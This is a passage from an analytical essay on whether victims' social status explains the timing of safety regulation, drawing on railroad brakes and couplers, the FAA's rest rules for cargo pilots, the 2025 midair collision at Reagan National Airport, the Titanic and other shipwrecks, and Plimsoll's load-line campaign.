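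Several western railroads, the Central Pacific, Union Pacific, Santa Fe and Northern Pacific, were adopting air brakes for freight by the early 1880s, sooner than other railroads. They had mountain routes, where stopping a train was hard, and their common ownership made it easier to coordinate. Their brakemen had no higher status than those on other railroads, so terrain and ownership must explain the early adoption.

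Status is still part of the explanation, however. In the early 1870s, the Central Pacific sometimes attached freight cars of fruit, salmon and silk to passenger trains. By then, according to online notes from Stanford University, the Union Pacific required air brakes on every car in a passenger train. Freight that travelled with passengers could therefore have air brakes. This was technically easy because passenger trains were short. The Pennsylvania Railroad also bought air brakes for the freight cars that carried livestock, a valuable cargo, while most freight crews still set brakes by hand.

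The technical obstacle was also easier to overcome than the long delay suggests. The Master Car-Builders' Association organized trials of freight brakes on the Burlington railroad in 1886 and 1887. By the end of 1887, fifteen years after the automatic brake of 1872, Westinghouse had widened the pipe and changed the valve so that each car itself released air from the pipe, and the signal to brake passed down the whole train almost at once. According to a dissertation that Usselman cites, concern about safety came before the invention on passenger trains, but only after it on freight trains. If so, there was no suitable brake in 1880 partly because so little effort had gone into developing one.

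The difference between the two groups is much smaller when measured from the date a workable brake existed for each type of train. Railroads took about eight years to equip passenger trains, from 1869 to 1877, and about thirteen to equip freight trains, from 1887 to 1900. They had roughly forty times as many freight cars to equip.

### The campaign for the Safety Appliance Act

In the 1880s, a small group of regulators, workers and managers began to campaign for better brakes and couplers on freight cars. Lorenzo Coffin, a former railroad commissioner from Iowa, lobbied Congress for six years. The railroad unions had begun partly to support injured workers and their families, and they strongly backed safety laws, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (1993). Ely Janney's automatic coupler, which locked when two cars met, was ready for freight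 cars at about the same time as the improved brake.

The ICC published its first accident statistics in 1889 and 1890. Aldrich says they proved how extraordinarily dangerous coupling and riding on freight cars were. The victims and the hazard had not changed, which suggests that traceability matters, but Adams had published figures on falls and coupling in Massachusetts ten years earlier without any comparable result. By 1890, the figures covered the whole country, the brakemen had organized, and there was equipment that a law could require.

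Congress passed the Safety Appliance Act in March 1893, despite opposition from many railroads. The act required every train in interstate commerce, from January 1898, to have enough air-braked cars for the engineer to control its speed without hand brakes. Cars also had to couple automatically, so that nobody needed to step between them. Each violation carried a $100 penalty, and a worker hurt by an illegal car could still recover damages even if he had known the risk. Railroads said the depression of the mid-1890s had left them unable to afford the equipment, and the Interstate Commerce Commission postponed full compliance until 1900.

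The railroads had begun to install the new brakes and couplers before the law required them. Aldrich dates this to 1888 and notes that the equipment raised productivity as well as safety. By 1891, according to the notes from Stanford University, the Northern Pacific had air brakes on 75–80% of its freight cars. The Act would have made little difference if every railroad had installed them as widely.

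Profit is only part of the explanation, though. The economic historian Albert Fishlow found that air brakes raised productivity much less than steel rails did, and suggested that it was rational for railroads to delay adopting them. Usselman replies that managers' private letters and public debates show they did not know what the economic effects would be. The Act also eased the problem of shared cars by letting a railroad that had equipped its own trains refuse cars without the equipment. The law's main effects were therefore probably to get slower companies to adopt the brakes and to make the brakes that others had already bought more useful.

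### Comparison with Britain

The coupler seems to have made coupling safer, as its supporters wanted. Between 1889 and 1901, the American death rate from coupling fell by 55% and almost reached the British rate. Deaths from falls and overhead obstructions dropped by 38%. But the death rate of American trainmen from all causes fell by only 14%, because deaths from all other causes rose from about 3.5 per thousand to 4.5.

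The death rate of British trainmen fell by 48% over the same period, and little of that came from safer coupling. American trainmen died at twice the British rate in 1889 and at more than three times the British rate by 1901. The Safety Appliance Act therefore looks like a failure when judged by the overall death rate, even though the coupling figures make it look like a great success.

The comparison with Britain also weakens the argument from status, because American passengers were probably less safe than British ones too. Aldrich gives similar reasons for both differences. Long distances, thin traffic and high wages led American companies to build cheaply and use few signals, so their trains crashed more often, endangering both passengers and crew. American railroads also carried mostly freight, which required more coupling and more riding on roofs. Adams agreed that travel was more dangerous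 in the United States than in Europe, but could not say by how much because nobody knew how many passengers American railroads carried. In Massachusetts, which kept better records, one passenger died for every 13 million journeys, close to Britain's one in 14.5 million.

The business cycle may explain part of the rise in other deaths after 1895. Traffic was light during the depression, and Aldrich observes that work became more dangerous whenever booms pushed the railroads to their limits. Managers may also have used the better brakes to run trains faster. They had debated the value of higher speeds before buying the brakes, but the death rates cannot show whether they then raised speeds. In 1904, the death rate of train crews and yard workers was still about 7.8 per thousand. Aldrich dates the steady decline in railroad workers' deaths to the years after 1910, when the liability law of 1908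 had made each death about ten times as expensive.

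## Passengers, cargo crews and legislators in American aviation

Freight trains got air brakes late partly because the early brakes did not work on long trains. American passenger and cargo airlines can be compared without that complication, because they fly many of the same aircraft, their pilots hold the same licences, and they answer to the same regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Lack of sleep also affects pilots in the same way whether they are carrying passengers or cargo.

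### The rest rule that left out cargo pilots

In February 2009, a regional airliner crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. The next year, Congress told the FAA to write new limits on pilots' working hours, based on the best available science. The FAA issued the rule in December 2011, and it took effect in January 2014. It covers only passenger flights, though cargo airlines may choose to follow it.

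The FAA left cargo airlines out of its duty and rest rules because of the cost. The FAA's *Flightcrew Member Duty and Rest Requirements* (2014) put the cost of covering them at about $452 million and the benefits at about $3 million, or $10 million on more favourable assumptions. The FAA had revised these figures after the Independent Pilots Association, which represents United Parcel Service pilots, sued the day after the original analysis was published. While preparing its defence, the FAA found errors in its estimate of the cargo costs and asked the court to wait while a government research centre checked the work.

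The gap between costs and benefits is so large mainly because a cargo plane carries so few people. At $11 million per statistical life, the rule would have to prevent about 41 deaths to justify $452 million. With two or three people in each crew, that means 14 to 20 fatal crashes, whereas preventing a single crash of an airliner with 50 people aboard would be enough. (This ignores the value of the aircraft and the danger to people on the ground. A cargo plane that hit an Amsterdam apartment block in 1992 killed 43 people, 39 of them on the ground.)

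A regulator who valued every life equally would therefore still protect passengers first. Even if the FAA had valued a cargo pilot's life at forty times a passenger's, the benefits would have been less than the costs, so the exclusion does not show that the FAA valued cargo pilots' lives less.

The pilots objected to any use of this calculation. In Occupational Health & Safety's *FAA Rejects Call to Expand Rest Rule to Cargo Operators* (2012), Robert Travis, the union's president, said Congress had not meant the FAA to deal with fatigue only if the cost was acceptable. The unions pointed out that the law listed twelve things for the FAA to consider, such as the time of day, the number of landings and research on sleep, and that cost was not among them. The FAA replied that the last item on the list was any other matter its administrator considered appropriate, and that every president since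 Reagan had required agencies to weigh costs against benefits. One of the presidential orders it cited also allows agencies to consider equity and fairness, but the FAA based its decision on total costs and benefits.

The FAA was more lenient with the passenger rule, which it issued even though its original analysis put the benefits for passenger airlines slightly below the costs in the base case. This could reflect greater concern for passengers, but a small shortfall is also easier to overlook than one of more than $440 million.

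In August 2013, a United Parcel Service plane crashed at Birmingham, Alabama, killing both pilots, and investigators listed fatigue among the contributing factors. Members of Congress have introduced several bills to end the exclusion of cargo flights from the fatigue rule. None had passed by 2025, and the rule still covered only passenger flights.

Cargo pilots are a poor example of low-status victims because they belong to the same profession as passenger pilots and had a union that could go to court within a day. The exclusion fits a narrower claim, that the operators of a machine get more protection when the machine also carries passengers, as in the earlier example of the boiler.

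### Commuter airlines and "one level of safety"

Until the mid-1990s, scheduled airlines flying planes with 30 seats or fewer could operate under looser rules than the large carriers. These commuter airlines also crashed more often per flight. Many of them sold seats under a large airline's name, so a traveller on a single ticket could fly one leg under the strict rules and the next under the looser ones. Because the two kinds of airline often carried the same people, the status of the passengers can hardly explain the difference in the rules.

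In April 1991, a commuter plane crashed at Brunswick, Georgia, killing all 23 people aboard, including former senator John Tower. Tower was the kind of victim Sydney Smith had in mind, but the rules for commuter airlines did not change for more than four years. Investigators blamed a fault in a propeller control, so the crash did not obviously support stricter operating rules.

Other crashes killed 18 people at Hibbing, Minnesota, in December 1993 and 15 near Raleigh, North Carolina, in December 1994. A crash at Roselawn, Indiana, killed 68 people in October 1994. People often group it with the others because the airline was a commuter carrier, but the plane had more than 30 seats and already flew under the strict rules.

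The FAA issued the commuter rule in December 1995, after a campaign for "one level of safety". Airlines flying scheduled planes with ten or more passenger seats had to meet the large carriers' standards, most of them by March 1997. Planes with nine seats or fewer mostly stayed under the looser rules. Planes of both sizes carried passengers, so the exception suggests that the number of people aboard mattered more than whether they were passengers or crew. The FAA later cited the rule as a precedent for weighing costs against benefits.

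The official accident rates cannot show how much the reform helped. They counted commuter airlines separately, and in 1997 most commuter traffic moved into the large carriers' category, so the later commuter figures cover mainly very small planes. A fair comparison would follow the same airlines before and after the change and account for the jets that were starting to replace their propeller planes. The airline in the 2009 Buffalo crash flew under the same rules as the large carriers, so common rules had not removed every difference in how airlines trained and scheduled their pilots.

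### Why passengers cannot choose a safer airline

Perrow attributes aviation's good safety record partly to the fact that frightened passengers can choose not to fly. This would give an airline a reason to be safer than its rivals if passengers could tell which airlines were safer.

Savage models a route with two airlines, a safer one that charges more (H) and a less safe one (L). A passenger prefers the safer airline if

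θ > (p_H − p_L) / (S_H − S_L),

where θ is the loss in money that she attaches to being in a crash, p is the fare and S is the probability that the flight avoids one. In this model, airlines should make their safety as different as possible, because an airline with a distinct product does not have to compete so hard on price. In fact, the safety records of most mainstream American airlines are statistically indistinguishable.

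One reason may be that the differences in safety are worth very little to each passenger. Suppose the risk of dying is one in ten million per flight on the safer airline and two in ten million on the other. A passenger who values her life at $11 million should pay only $1.10 more for the safer flight. That would fund little extra maintenance, though dread of flying might raise the figure.

Passengers also have trouble finding out which airline is safer. Savage notes that many crashes have bizarre causes, which leave it unclear whether to blame the airline or the weather. Figures on pilot errors and engine failures are hard to obtain and interpret. Airlines consider it unseemly to advertise a better crash record than their competitors', and doing so might frighten people away from flying. Service is not a reliable clue either. Savage cites two studies by the same researchers. One found no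 link between safety and service complaints at nine major American airlines, while the other found that regional airlines with more complaints also had more safety incidents.

An airline can exploit this ignorance by spending less on safety while charging the usual fares. It saves money immediately, but its crash rate may not visibly rise for several years. Pressure from customers therefore does little to explain why airlines are safe. Regulation, the pilots' unions and the airlines' own losses in a crash probably explain more.

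An airline's planes and pilots move between routes, so Savage treats the airline as equally safe on all of them. If it takes extra care because senators fly with it, its other passengers are safer too. Dangers at a particular airport, however, affect every airline that flies there, and no airline can remove them alone. A passenger would learn nothing about these dangers by comparing airlines.

### Legislators at Reagan National Airport

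Many members of Congress regularly use Reagan National, the airport closest to the Capitol. They also make the laws that govern it, including those that limit the number of flights. If decision-makers are more cautious about risks they face themselves, members of Congress should have been cautious there.

In May 2024, Congress passed a law that reauthorized the FAA for five years and added five daily round trips between Reagan National and distant cities. Senators from Virginia and Maryland objected that the airport was already overloaded, and pointed to a near-collision on its runways that April. They had other reasons to object, since some of their constituents lived under the flight paths and the airport competed with others in their states. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Overwhelmingly Approves FAA Reauthorization Act* lists Maria Cantwell, Ted Cruz, Tammy Duckworth and Jerry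 Moran as the bill's sponsors.

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with an American Airlines regional jet that was about to land there. All 64 people on the jet and the three soldiers on the helicopter died. The five new round trips had not yet started, so they did not contribute to the collision. The jet had come from Wichita, in Moran's home state of Kansas, and he said he had often taken that flight.

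The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates crashes, blamed long-standing failures in its report *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). The NTSB found that the FAA had let helicopters fly directly beneath the path of landing airliners. The FAA had data showing repeated close encounters, but it did not analyse the data sufficiently or act on warnings from local controllers.

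In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, NTSB chairwoman Homendy (2026) told Congress that controllers relied heavily on helicopter pilots to see airliners and keep clear of them. On the night of the collision, one controller was handling both helicopters and airplanes, up to 12 aircraft at once, although there were enough staff to divide the work. A manager at the tower testified that controllers would "just make it work" when traffic was heavy. The jet's crew detected the helicopter about one second before impact, and the helicopter's crew never realized they were about to collide.

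Axios' *D.C. helicopter, jet collision fueled by array of failures, NTSB say* (2026) reports that the NTSB also listed an "unsustainable airport arrival rate" among the factors. Congress had therefore voted for more flights at an airport that investigators believed already had too many.

Being exposed to the risk themselves evidently did not make legislators cautious enough to refuse the flights. Few of them can have known how often helicopters and airliners came close to each other there, since even the FAA had not studied the data properly. The Lord Chancellor had been equally untroubled about travelling in a locked railway carriage.

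Even a well-informed legislator might have voted the same way for selfish reasons. Suppose a senator takes 80 flights a year through the airport, each with a one-in-ten-million risk of death. If her life is valued at $11 million, eliminating that risk would be worth $88 a year to her. A new direct flight that saves two hours each time would save her 160 hours a year. Her vote would still have served her own interests if the risk had been ten times as high. The other passengers face the same small risk, and their combined loss could be large, but concern for her own safety gives her no reason to count it.

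### What changed after the collision

The FAA removed the helicopter route, restricted other helicopter traffic, reduced the rate of arrivals and added controllers, according to Flying's *NTSB Cites Multiple Factors Behind Washington Midair Collision*. Members of Congress had also used the airport before the collision, so their exposure alone cannot explain why the FAA acted only afterwards. The deaths may have made legislators notice the danger. Bereaved families also lobbied Congress, and the public could blame officials for the deaths. Any of these could have produced the response.

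Much of the argument in Congress concerned a receiver called ADS-B In, which shows pilots the position of nearby aircraft. Most aircraft in busy airspace must broadcast their position, but they do not have to carry the receiver. The Army helicopter was not broadcasting. The NTSB found that a warning system using the receiver could have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision. CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* (2026) notes that the NTSB had recommended requiring the equipment since 2008, but the FAA had not done so. Hamaad Raza, whose wife died on the jet, had often reassured her that flying was safe. He told reporters that he had had "blind trust" in American aviation, according to The Straits Times' *US Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* (2026).

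Cruz and Cantwell, two sponsors of the 2024 law, also wrote the Senate's response to the crash, the ROTOR Act. The Senate passed it unanimously in December 2025. In February 2026, it fell one vote short of the two-thirds majority it needed under a fast-track House procedure. According to CBS News' *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision*, the Pentagon had endorsed the bill but withdrew its support days before the vote, citing its cost and risks to military security.

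The House passed its own bill, the ALERT Act, by 396 votes to 10 in April. Don Beyer, whose district includes the airport, voted for it but complained that it exempted some private aircraft and said that the rate of arrivals was still too high (Falls Church News-Press, *Beyer Delivers Floor Remarks on ALERT Act*, 2026). The bill also exempted fighters, bombers and drones from its requirements for military aircraft. The victims' families thought it relied on technology that was not ready to install, so operators would soon ask for more time.

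On 17 November 2026, Cruz and Cantwell announced an agreement in principle to require the receivers on civilian aircraft. Funk (2026) reports in *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* that Cruz hoped to pass the bill by the end of the year. In December, the Army postponed its plan to resume training flights around the airport that month, according to Boursorama's *L'armée américaine accepte de reporter la reprise des vols d'hélicoptères*. Legislators had still not agreed on the rules for military aircraft, although soldiers had died in the collision too.

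## The Titanic and other shipwrecks compared

Many people believe that the Titanic led to reform because rich people died on it. When it struck an iceberg on the night of 14 April 1912, it was carrying John Jacob Astor, one of the richest men in the United States; J. Bruce Ismay, chairman of the White Star Line, which ran the ship; Thomas Andrews, who had led its design; and hundreds of emigrants in third class. If danger to powerful people makes an industry careful, the Titanic should have had plenty of lifeboats before it sailed, and its loss should have led to faster reform than wrecks that killed similar numbers of poorer people.

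### A lifeboat rule that stopped at 10,000 tons

The Board of Trade, the British department responsible for shipping, set the number of lifeboats by a ship's gross tonnage, which measures its internal volume, rather than by the number of people aboard. The British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry, led by Lord Mersey, explained the rule in *Board of Trade's Administration*. The Board's 1894 table stopped at "10,000 and upwards" because the largest emigrant steamer then afloat was under 13,000 tons. Every ship of 10,000 tons or more needed 16 boats with a total capacity of 5,500 cubic feet. Emigrant ships like the Titanic had to add another 75% of that capacity in boats or rafts, for a total of 9,625 cubic feet, which was enough for 962 people at 10 cubic feet each.

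The Titanic measured 46,328 tons and could legally carry 3,547 people. Its lifeboats had 1,178 places, which was more than the law required but too few for the 2,201 people aboard. If the ship had been full, two-thirds of the people aboard would have had no place in a lifeboat.

Officials had known for decades that such rules left people without boats. In 1887, a House of Commons committee recommended that passenger ships carry enough boats and other equipment to save everyone in moderate weather. Sir Alfred Chalmers, the Board's nautical adviser until 1911, told the inquiry why he had not changed the table. He said that Atlantic liners had an excellent record, newer ships were stronger, and wireless could summon help. More boats would clutter the decks and need extra men to handle them, and many owners already carried more than the law required. Mersey found much force in this explanation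 but did not think it justified the delay. In February 1911, the Board's principal ship surveyor had drafted a scale that would have provided boats for everyone aboard on the night of the disaster, though he would have let owners provide fewer on ships with good watertight compartments. The Board had still not changed the rule when the Titanic sailed.

The lifeboat rules for cargo ships were stricter. *Testimony of Sir Walter J. Howell, recalled*, from the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry, records that a foreign-going cargo steamer had to carry enough boats on each side for everyone aboard, which meant twice as many places as people. Mersey asked whether a man was therefore safer on a cargo ship than on an emigrant ship, as far as lifeboats were concerned, and the Attorney-General agreed. The rules gave ordinary sailors on cargo ships better lifeboat protection than Astor had on the Titanic.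 These boats cost little and took up little deck space because cargo ships had small crews.

The shortage was also concentrated on the biggest ships. In October 1912, a member of Parliament speaking for the shipowners told the Commons that 90% of British foreign-going passenger and emigrant steamers already had boats or rafts for everyone (Hansard). The exceptions included the great liners, on which the rich liked to travel. Ismay, who survived, and Andrews, who drowned, both sailed on the Titanic despite its shortage of boats, presumably because they did not expect to need them.

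### Who survived

The inquiry published these numbers of survivors in its *Account of the Saving and Rescue of those who Survived*:

| | Men | Women | Children | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First class | 57 of 175 (33%) | 140 of 144 (97%) | 6 of 6 | 203 of 325 (62%) |
| Second class | 14 of 168 (8%) | 80 of 93 (86%) | 24 of 24 | 118 of 285 (41%) |
| Third class | 75 of 462 (16%) | 76 of 165 (46%) | 27 of 79 (34%) | 178 of 706 (25%) |
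| Crew | 192 of 862 (22%) | 20 of 23 (87%) | none | 212 of 885 (24%) |

The larger proportion of men in third class explains little of the gap. If third class had had the same mix of men, women and children as first class, but kept its own survival rate for each group, only about 30% of its passengers would have survived. Among men, however, survival did not follow status. Men in second class were less likely to survive than men in third class or the crew. Among the crew, 65% of the deck department survived, compared with about 20% of the stewards, cooks and engine-room men. Some sailors got places in the boats because they had to man them.

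In its *Findings of the Court*, the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry blamed the gap in survival between the classes mainly on the position of their quarters and the number of foreigners in third class. In its account of the third-class passengers, it also mentioned their reluctance to leave the ship and their baggage. It denied that the crew had discriminated against them, but it called no third-class passengers as witnesses. Its own figures suggest that nationality mattered little. In third class, it counted 100 survivors among 410 foreigners (24%), which leaves 78 among the 296 British and Irish passengers (26%), although the two groups may have had different proportions of women.

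Survival rates by class are weak evidence for the elite-victim hypothesis, because the hypothesis is about spending on prevention. Even in first class, two-thirds of the men died. At least eight boats left before they were full, so better drills and faster loading could have saved hundreds more people without more boats.

### From the ice patrol to the treaty

In the first response to the Titanic disaster, the US Navy quickly sent two cruisers to watch for ice off Newfoundland for the rest of the dangerous season, according to Bassett's *International Ice Observation and Ice Patrol Service*. No such patrol had existed before. Two cutters of the Revenue Cutter Service took over in 1913, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *International Ice Patrol History*.

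Shipowners also acted before the law changed. A newspaper report from June 1912, preserved in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, describes an extraordinary demand for lifeboats at Belfast, where owners wanted places for everyone aboard. They may have expected a new law, feared losing passengers, or been shocked by the deaths. That month, The New Zealand Herald's *The Titanic Inquiry* (1912) reported that the United States intended to regulate ships bringing passengers to its ports, and that this was forcing the Board of Trade to act. A country that received British ships could therefore put pressure on their owners even if the British government did nothing.

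Mersey recommended in July 1912 that passenger ships carry boats or rafts for everyone on board, except where this was impracticable. On 5 September, less than five months after the sinking, the Board of Trade published draft rules requiring lifeboats for all. The shipowners' spokesman complained that so many heavy boats on the top deck would make some ships unstable, and said owners needed freedom to use rafts and other devices. Britain issued new life-saving rules in 1914 (listed in the Irish Statute Book).

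Thirteen countries signed the first Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) in London on 20 January 1914. It set up a permanent ice patrol, required lifeboats and lifejackets for everyone on the ships it covered, and made crews hold drills. Only five countries ratified it, according to The National Archives' *The Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS)*. Britain did so in December 1914 but reserved the right to delay enforcing some provisions until the war ended. *The International Conference on Safety of Life at Sea, 1914* (Phillips and Sirkar, 2012) explains that the convention did not come into force in July 1915 as planned, though several countries adopted parts of it in their own laws.

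Eighteen countries attended a second conference in 1929, and its convention came into force in 1933, according to *Surviving disaster* (2000) by the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations shipping agency. The full international response to the Titanic therefore took 21 years. The First World War explains much of the delay, but a decade also passed between the armistice and the second conference.

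### What the treaty did for crews

The 1914 convention covered powered merchant ships carrying more than 12 passengers between countries (Marine Review, *Safety at Sea*, 1914). It required a lifeboat place for everyone aboard, which helped the crews of these ships as much as the passengers. Crews on cargo ships gained much less. The convention required radio on ships without passengers only if at least 50 people were aboard (Marine Review), and many cargo ships had smaller crews than that.

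The 1929 convention made the same division. Its text, printed in the *Merchant Shipping (Safety And Load Line Conventions) Act 1932* (1932), applied the chapters on construction and lifeboats only to passenger ships on international voyages. Cargo ships of 1,600 tons or more had to carry radio, and the chapter on navigation covered all ships. The convention did not require cargo ships of 500 tons or more to have a safety certificate until the 1948 version, and the 1960 version extended many more passenger-ship rules to them.

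The difference is weaker evidence of neglect of low-status workers than it seems. British cargo ships already had to carry lifeboats for everyone on board, so their crews had less need of a treaty requiring them. The 1932 Act also adopted an international convention against overloading, which protected cargo crews. In the United States, the Seamen's Act of March 1915 combined new lifeboat rules with better working conditions for sailors. The seamen's union had been campaigning for such a law since before the Titanic sank, and the disaster made people more willing to listen.

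An exemption in the 1929 convention left poor passengers with less protection. Governments could excuse ships carrying large numbers of passengers without berths, such as those in the pilgrim trade, if they thought full compliance impracticable. These ships still needed a lifejacket for every person and as many lifeboats as the trade would allow. In 1931, the governments of India, the Netherlands and several colonies signed separate rules for them at Simla. Pilgrims were in as much danger of drowning as tourists, but giving everyone on a crowded ship a place in a boat would have meant selling fewer tickets or charging more for them. The exemption fits both the hypothesis and the economists' point that safety rules usually require less protection for people who can pay less.

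### Three wrecks with poorer victims

The victims of the General Slocum, the Eastland and the Doña Paz had much less money and influence than the Titanic's first-class passengers. All three passenger vessels were on domestic trips, so the lifeboat chapter of a treaty like SOLAS would not have covered them.

| Wreck | Deaths | Victims | Main legal response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Slocum, 1904 | About 1,000 | Mostly women and children from a German-American parish | Congress tightened the steamboat laws | 9 months |
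| Titanic, 1912 | 1,490 | 817 passengers of all classes and 673 crew | British draft rules, then an international treaty | 5 months for the draft, 21 years for a treaty in force |
| Eastland, 1915 | 844 | Mostly factory workers and their families | No major new safety law, and a lawsuit that brought little compensation | 20 years for the lawsuit |
| Doña Paz, 1987 | Perhaps 4,400 | Filipino passengers travelling before Christmas | A Supreme Court ruling on liability, and later a general shipping law | 12 years for the ruling, 16 for the law |

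The General Slocum caught fire on New York's East River on 15 June 1904 while taking members of a Lutheran parish from the Lower East Side on an outing. The hoses burst, the crew could not free the lifeboats, and the cork in many lifejackets had rotted. A federal inspector had passed the ship weeks earlier. President Theodore Roosevelt appointed a commission, senior inspectors lost their jobs, and Congress changed the law in March 1905. The captain was later sent to prison, but none of the company's directors were.

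Congress acted within a year for the families of an immigrant neighbourhood. The families had some political influence, since their parish was well organized and New York had many German-American voters. But few people would have called them an elite, and the elite-victim hypothesis would not have predicted such a quick response.

The Eastland fits it better. On 24 July 1915, the ship rolled over beside its dock in the Chicago River with about 2,500 people aboard, most of them Western Electric workers and their families bound for a company picnic. More passengers died than on the Titanic. A federal judge in Michigan refused to send the accused officials and officers to Illinois for trial. In 1935, an appeals court upheld a ruling that limited the owner's liability to the value of the wreck, and the cost of raising the ship had first claim on that money.

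The Titanic's rich and prominent victims did not fare much better in court, however, because American law also let the White Star Line limit its liability. In 1916 the claimants settled for about $664,000, a small fraction of what they had demanded.

The Eastland also complicates the comparison because safety equipment may have contributed to her capsize. She had a history of leaning dangerously, and three weeks before the disaster her owners put more boats and rafts on her upper decks, which allowed them to carry more people. The transport historian George Hilton argued in *Eastland: Legacy of the Titanic* (1995) that this extra weight was the final cause of the capsize. If he is right, a remedy inspired by the Titanic helped kill hundreds of factory workers. The shipowners' spokesman had warned of much the same danger in 1912, and although the warning served the owners' interests, it had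 some basis.

The ferry Doña Paz was sailing from Leyte and Samar to Manila on 20 December 1987 when she collided with the oil tanker Vector, and both ships burned. Only 26 people survived. The ferry's official passenger list had about 1,500 names, but later estimates put the dead at roughly 4,400, which would make this the deadliest peacetime shipwreck. The authorities blamed the tanker, which was sailing without a valid licence or a qualified captain.

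In 1999, the Philippine Supreme Court held the owner of the tanker Vector liable and cleared the oil company that had chartered it. The case concerned a schoolteacher and his daughter, neither of whom was on the passenger list of the ferry, the Doña Paz. Relatives of other unlisted passengers first had to prove that the victims had been aboard, which made it harder to use the courts. The country passed its main law on domestic shipping in 2004, largely to promote the industry, though it also covered safety. Sulpicio Lines, the ferry's owner, lost another ship with hundreds of people ten months after the Doña Paz, and one with more than 800 in 2008.

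The hypothesis can explain the weak response to the Doña Paz, but so can conditions in the Philippines in 1987, when there was little money for inspectors and many islands depended on cheap ferries. The General Slocum and the Eastland make a fairer comparison because they sank in the same country eleven years apart and killed people of broadly similar standing. Only the General Slocum disaster quickly led to an important safety law, so something other than the victims' status must explain the difference.

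### The Derbyshire and her 44 dead

The Derbyshire, a British ship about twice the Titanic's tonnage, disappeared south of Japan on 9 September 1980 while carrying iron ore through a typhoon. All 44 people aboard died: 42 crew and two of their wives. The crew sent no distress call, and the wreck lay more than four kilometres underwater.

The Derbyshire families campaigned for an inquiry, but the government held one only after a sister ship broke up off Ireland in 1986. In 1989 the inquiry concluded that the weather had probably overwhelmed the Derbyshire. In 1994, a search paid for by the International Transport Workers' Federation, a group of unions, found the wreck. Official surveys followed, and government assessors suggested in 1998 that the crew had not secured a hatch properly. A reopened inquiry cleared the crew in 2000. It found that water had probably entered the bow through damaged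 ventilators and air pipes, lowering it so that heavy seas broke the cover of the first cargo hold.

New SOLAS rules on the strength of bulk carriers, which carry loose cargo such as ore, came into force in July 1999. They were a response to a long series of losses that included the Derbyshire. Stronger standards for hatch covers at the front of the ship, which dealt more directly with her loss, took effect in January 2005, more than 24 years after she sank.

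The difficulty of tracing the cause explains much of the delay. Nobody could show what had happened until someone found the wreck, and the official explanation changed twice as the evidence improved. The victims' low status and the small number of deaths are other possible reasons. Unlike many crews from poorer countries lost on other bulk carriers, this crew had unions and families with enough power to pay for a search and keep pressing the government.

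### How Plimsoll won a law for sailors

The best evidence against the hypothesis comes from the 1870s, when Parliament passed a law to protect ordinary sailors, the kind of victims Perrow later described as low-status and poorly organized. Owners could profit from overloading a ship, and even from its sinking if they had insured it for more than it was worth. In the model's terms, such an owner might have had no financial reason to prevent an accident. Sailors could not easily protect themselves by refusing to sail, because courts could imprison men who signed on and then refused.

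Samuel Plimsoll, a coal merchant who represented the inland town of Derby in Parliament, published *Our Seamen* in 1873 to expose these "coffin ships". He wanted inspections and a line on the hull to show how deeply a ship could safely be loaded. When Benjamin Disraeli's government dropped its shipping bill in July 1875, Plimsoll shouted in the Commons that some members were villains who sent sailors to their deaths. Public meetings and newspapers supported him, and the government passed a temporary law within weeks. The Merchant Shipping Act of 1876 made load lines compulsory.

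Plimsoll was the kind of political entrepreneur that Wilson describes, and he had several advantages that made up for the victims' low status. The Reform Act of 1867 had given the vote to many working men in towns. Sailors at sea could not vote, but their neighbours and fellow trade unionists could. Plimsoll also had a seat in Parliament, and he gave the public identifiable villains to blame instead of the sea. The remedy, a painted line, was cheap and easy to understand, and anyone on a quay could see whether it was under water.

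The 1876 Act, the first success of the sailors' champion, was partly symbolic. It let each owner decide where to put the load line, so an unscrupulous one could place it too high. Parliament did not require officially fixed positions until 1890, and an international load-line convention followed in 1930. Sailors without powerful allies might have waited even longer.

The shipowners' spokesman told the Commons in 1912 that the average annual loss of life in the British merchant fleet had dropped from 2,000 to 700 in twenty years, although ships were making many more voyages. He credited the industry's freedom from interference, but load lines had become stricter just before that period, and steamers were replacing sailing ships. Deaths had fallen by about two-thirds before the Titanic sank, though these figures do not show how much of the drop was due to load lines.

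### Death tolls, defects and forgotten wrecks

The number of deaths does not explain the speed of reform. The Doña Paz disaster killed the most people but led to one of the weakest responses, while the General Slocum disaster killed roughly a thousand and led to a new law in nine months. The effect of press coverage is harder to judge. The Titanic was on its maiden voyage between two countries with large newspapers, and reporters could interview famous survivors in New York. Newspapers also covered the Eastland heavily, but it sank during the First World War, two months after a German submarine torpedoed the Lusitania. Coverage also depends partly on the victims' status, so it may be one way that status affects reform.

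An explanation based on visible defects with simple remedies fits the cases better. Anyone could understand rotten lifejackets, missing lifeboats or a ship loaded too deeply. Understanding the Eastland's instability and the Derbyshire's flooded bow took calculations and, for the Derbyshire, a search of the seabed. Mersey's inquiry also found that the Titanic had been going too fast and had too few lookouts, but people remember the lifeboats. Owners buy a lifeboat once, while slowing down near ice lengthens every voyage. Schröder-Hinrichs, Hollnagel and Baldauf (2012), in *From Titanic to Costa Concordia*, argue more generally that maritime inquiries look for a technical fix to the last accident and neglect the human and organizational problems behind it.

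The choice of cases may matter most. People remember the Titanic partly because reform followed, so comparing it with wrecks chosen for their lack of reform almost guarantees a difference. A fair test would list every wreck above a certain death toll and record who died, how clear the cause was and how soon the rules changed. It would include the Arctic, an American liner that sank in 1854 with some 400 people aboard and lifeboats for fewer than half of them. Many of the ship's passengers were wealthy, and the dead included the wife and two children of Edward Collins, who ran the shipping line, but no law requiring lifeboats for everyone followed.

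## Coal mining and the difference between disasters and daily deaths

Shipwreck victims differ in wealth and nationality, so it is hard to tell why some wrecks led to reform and others did not. In coal mines, nearly all the dead are miners. If an explosion leads to a new law and a year of roof falls does not, the victims' class cannot be the reason. The deaths differ in how many miners die at once, how visible the cause is, and whether the miners are organized. Comparisons within a single period are the most reliable, because miners' standing changed over time. Many of those who died in 1907 were recent immigrants, who had less political influence than the miners of the 1960s.

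### American and British coal mines

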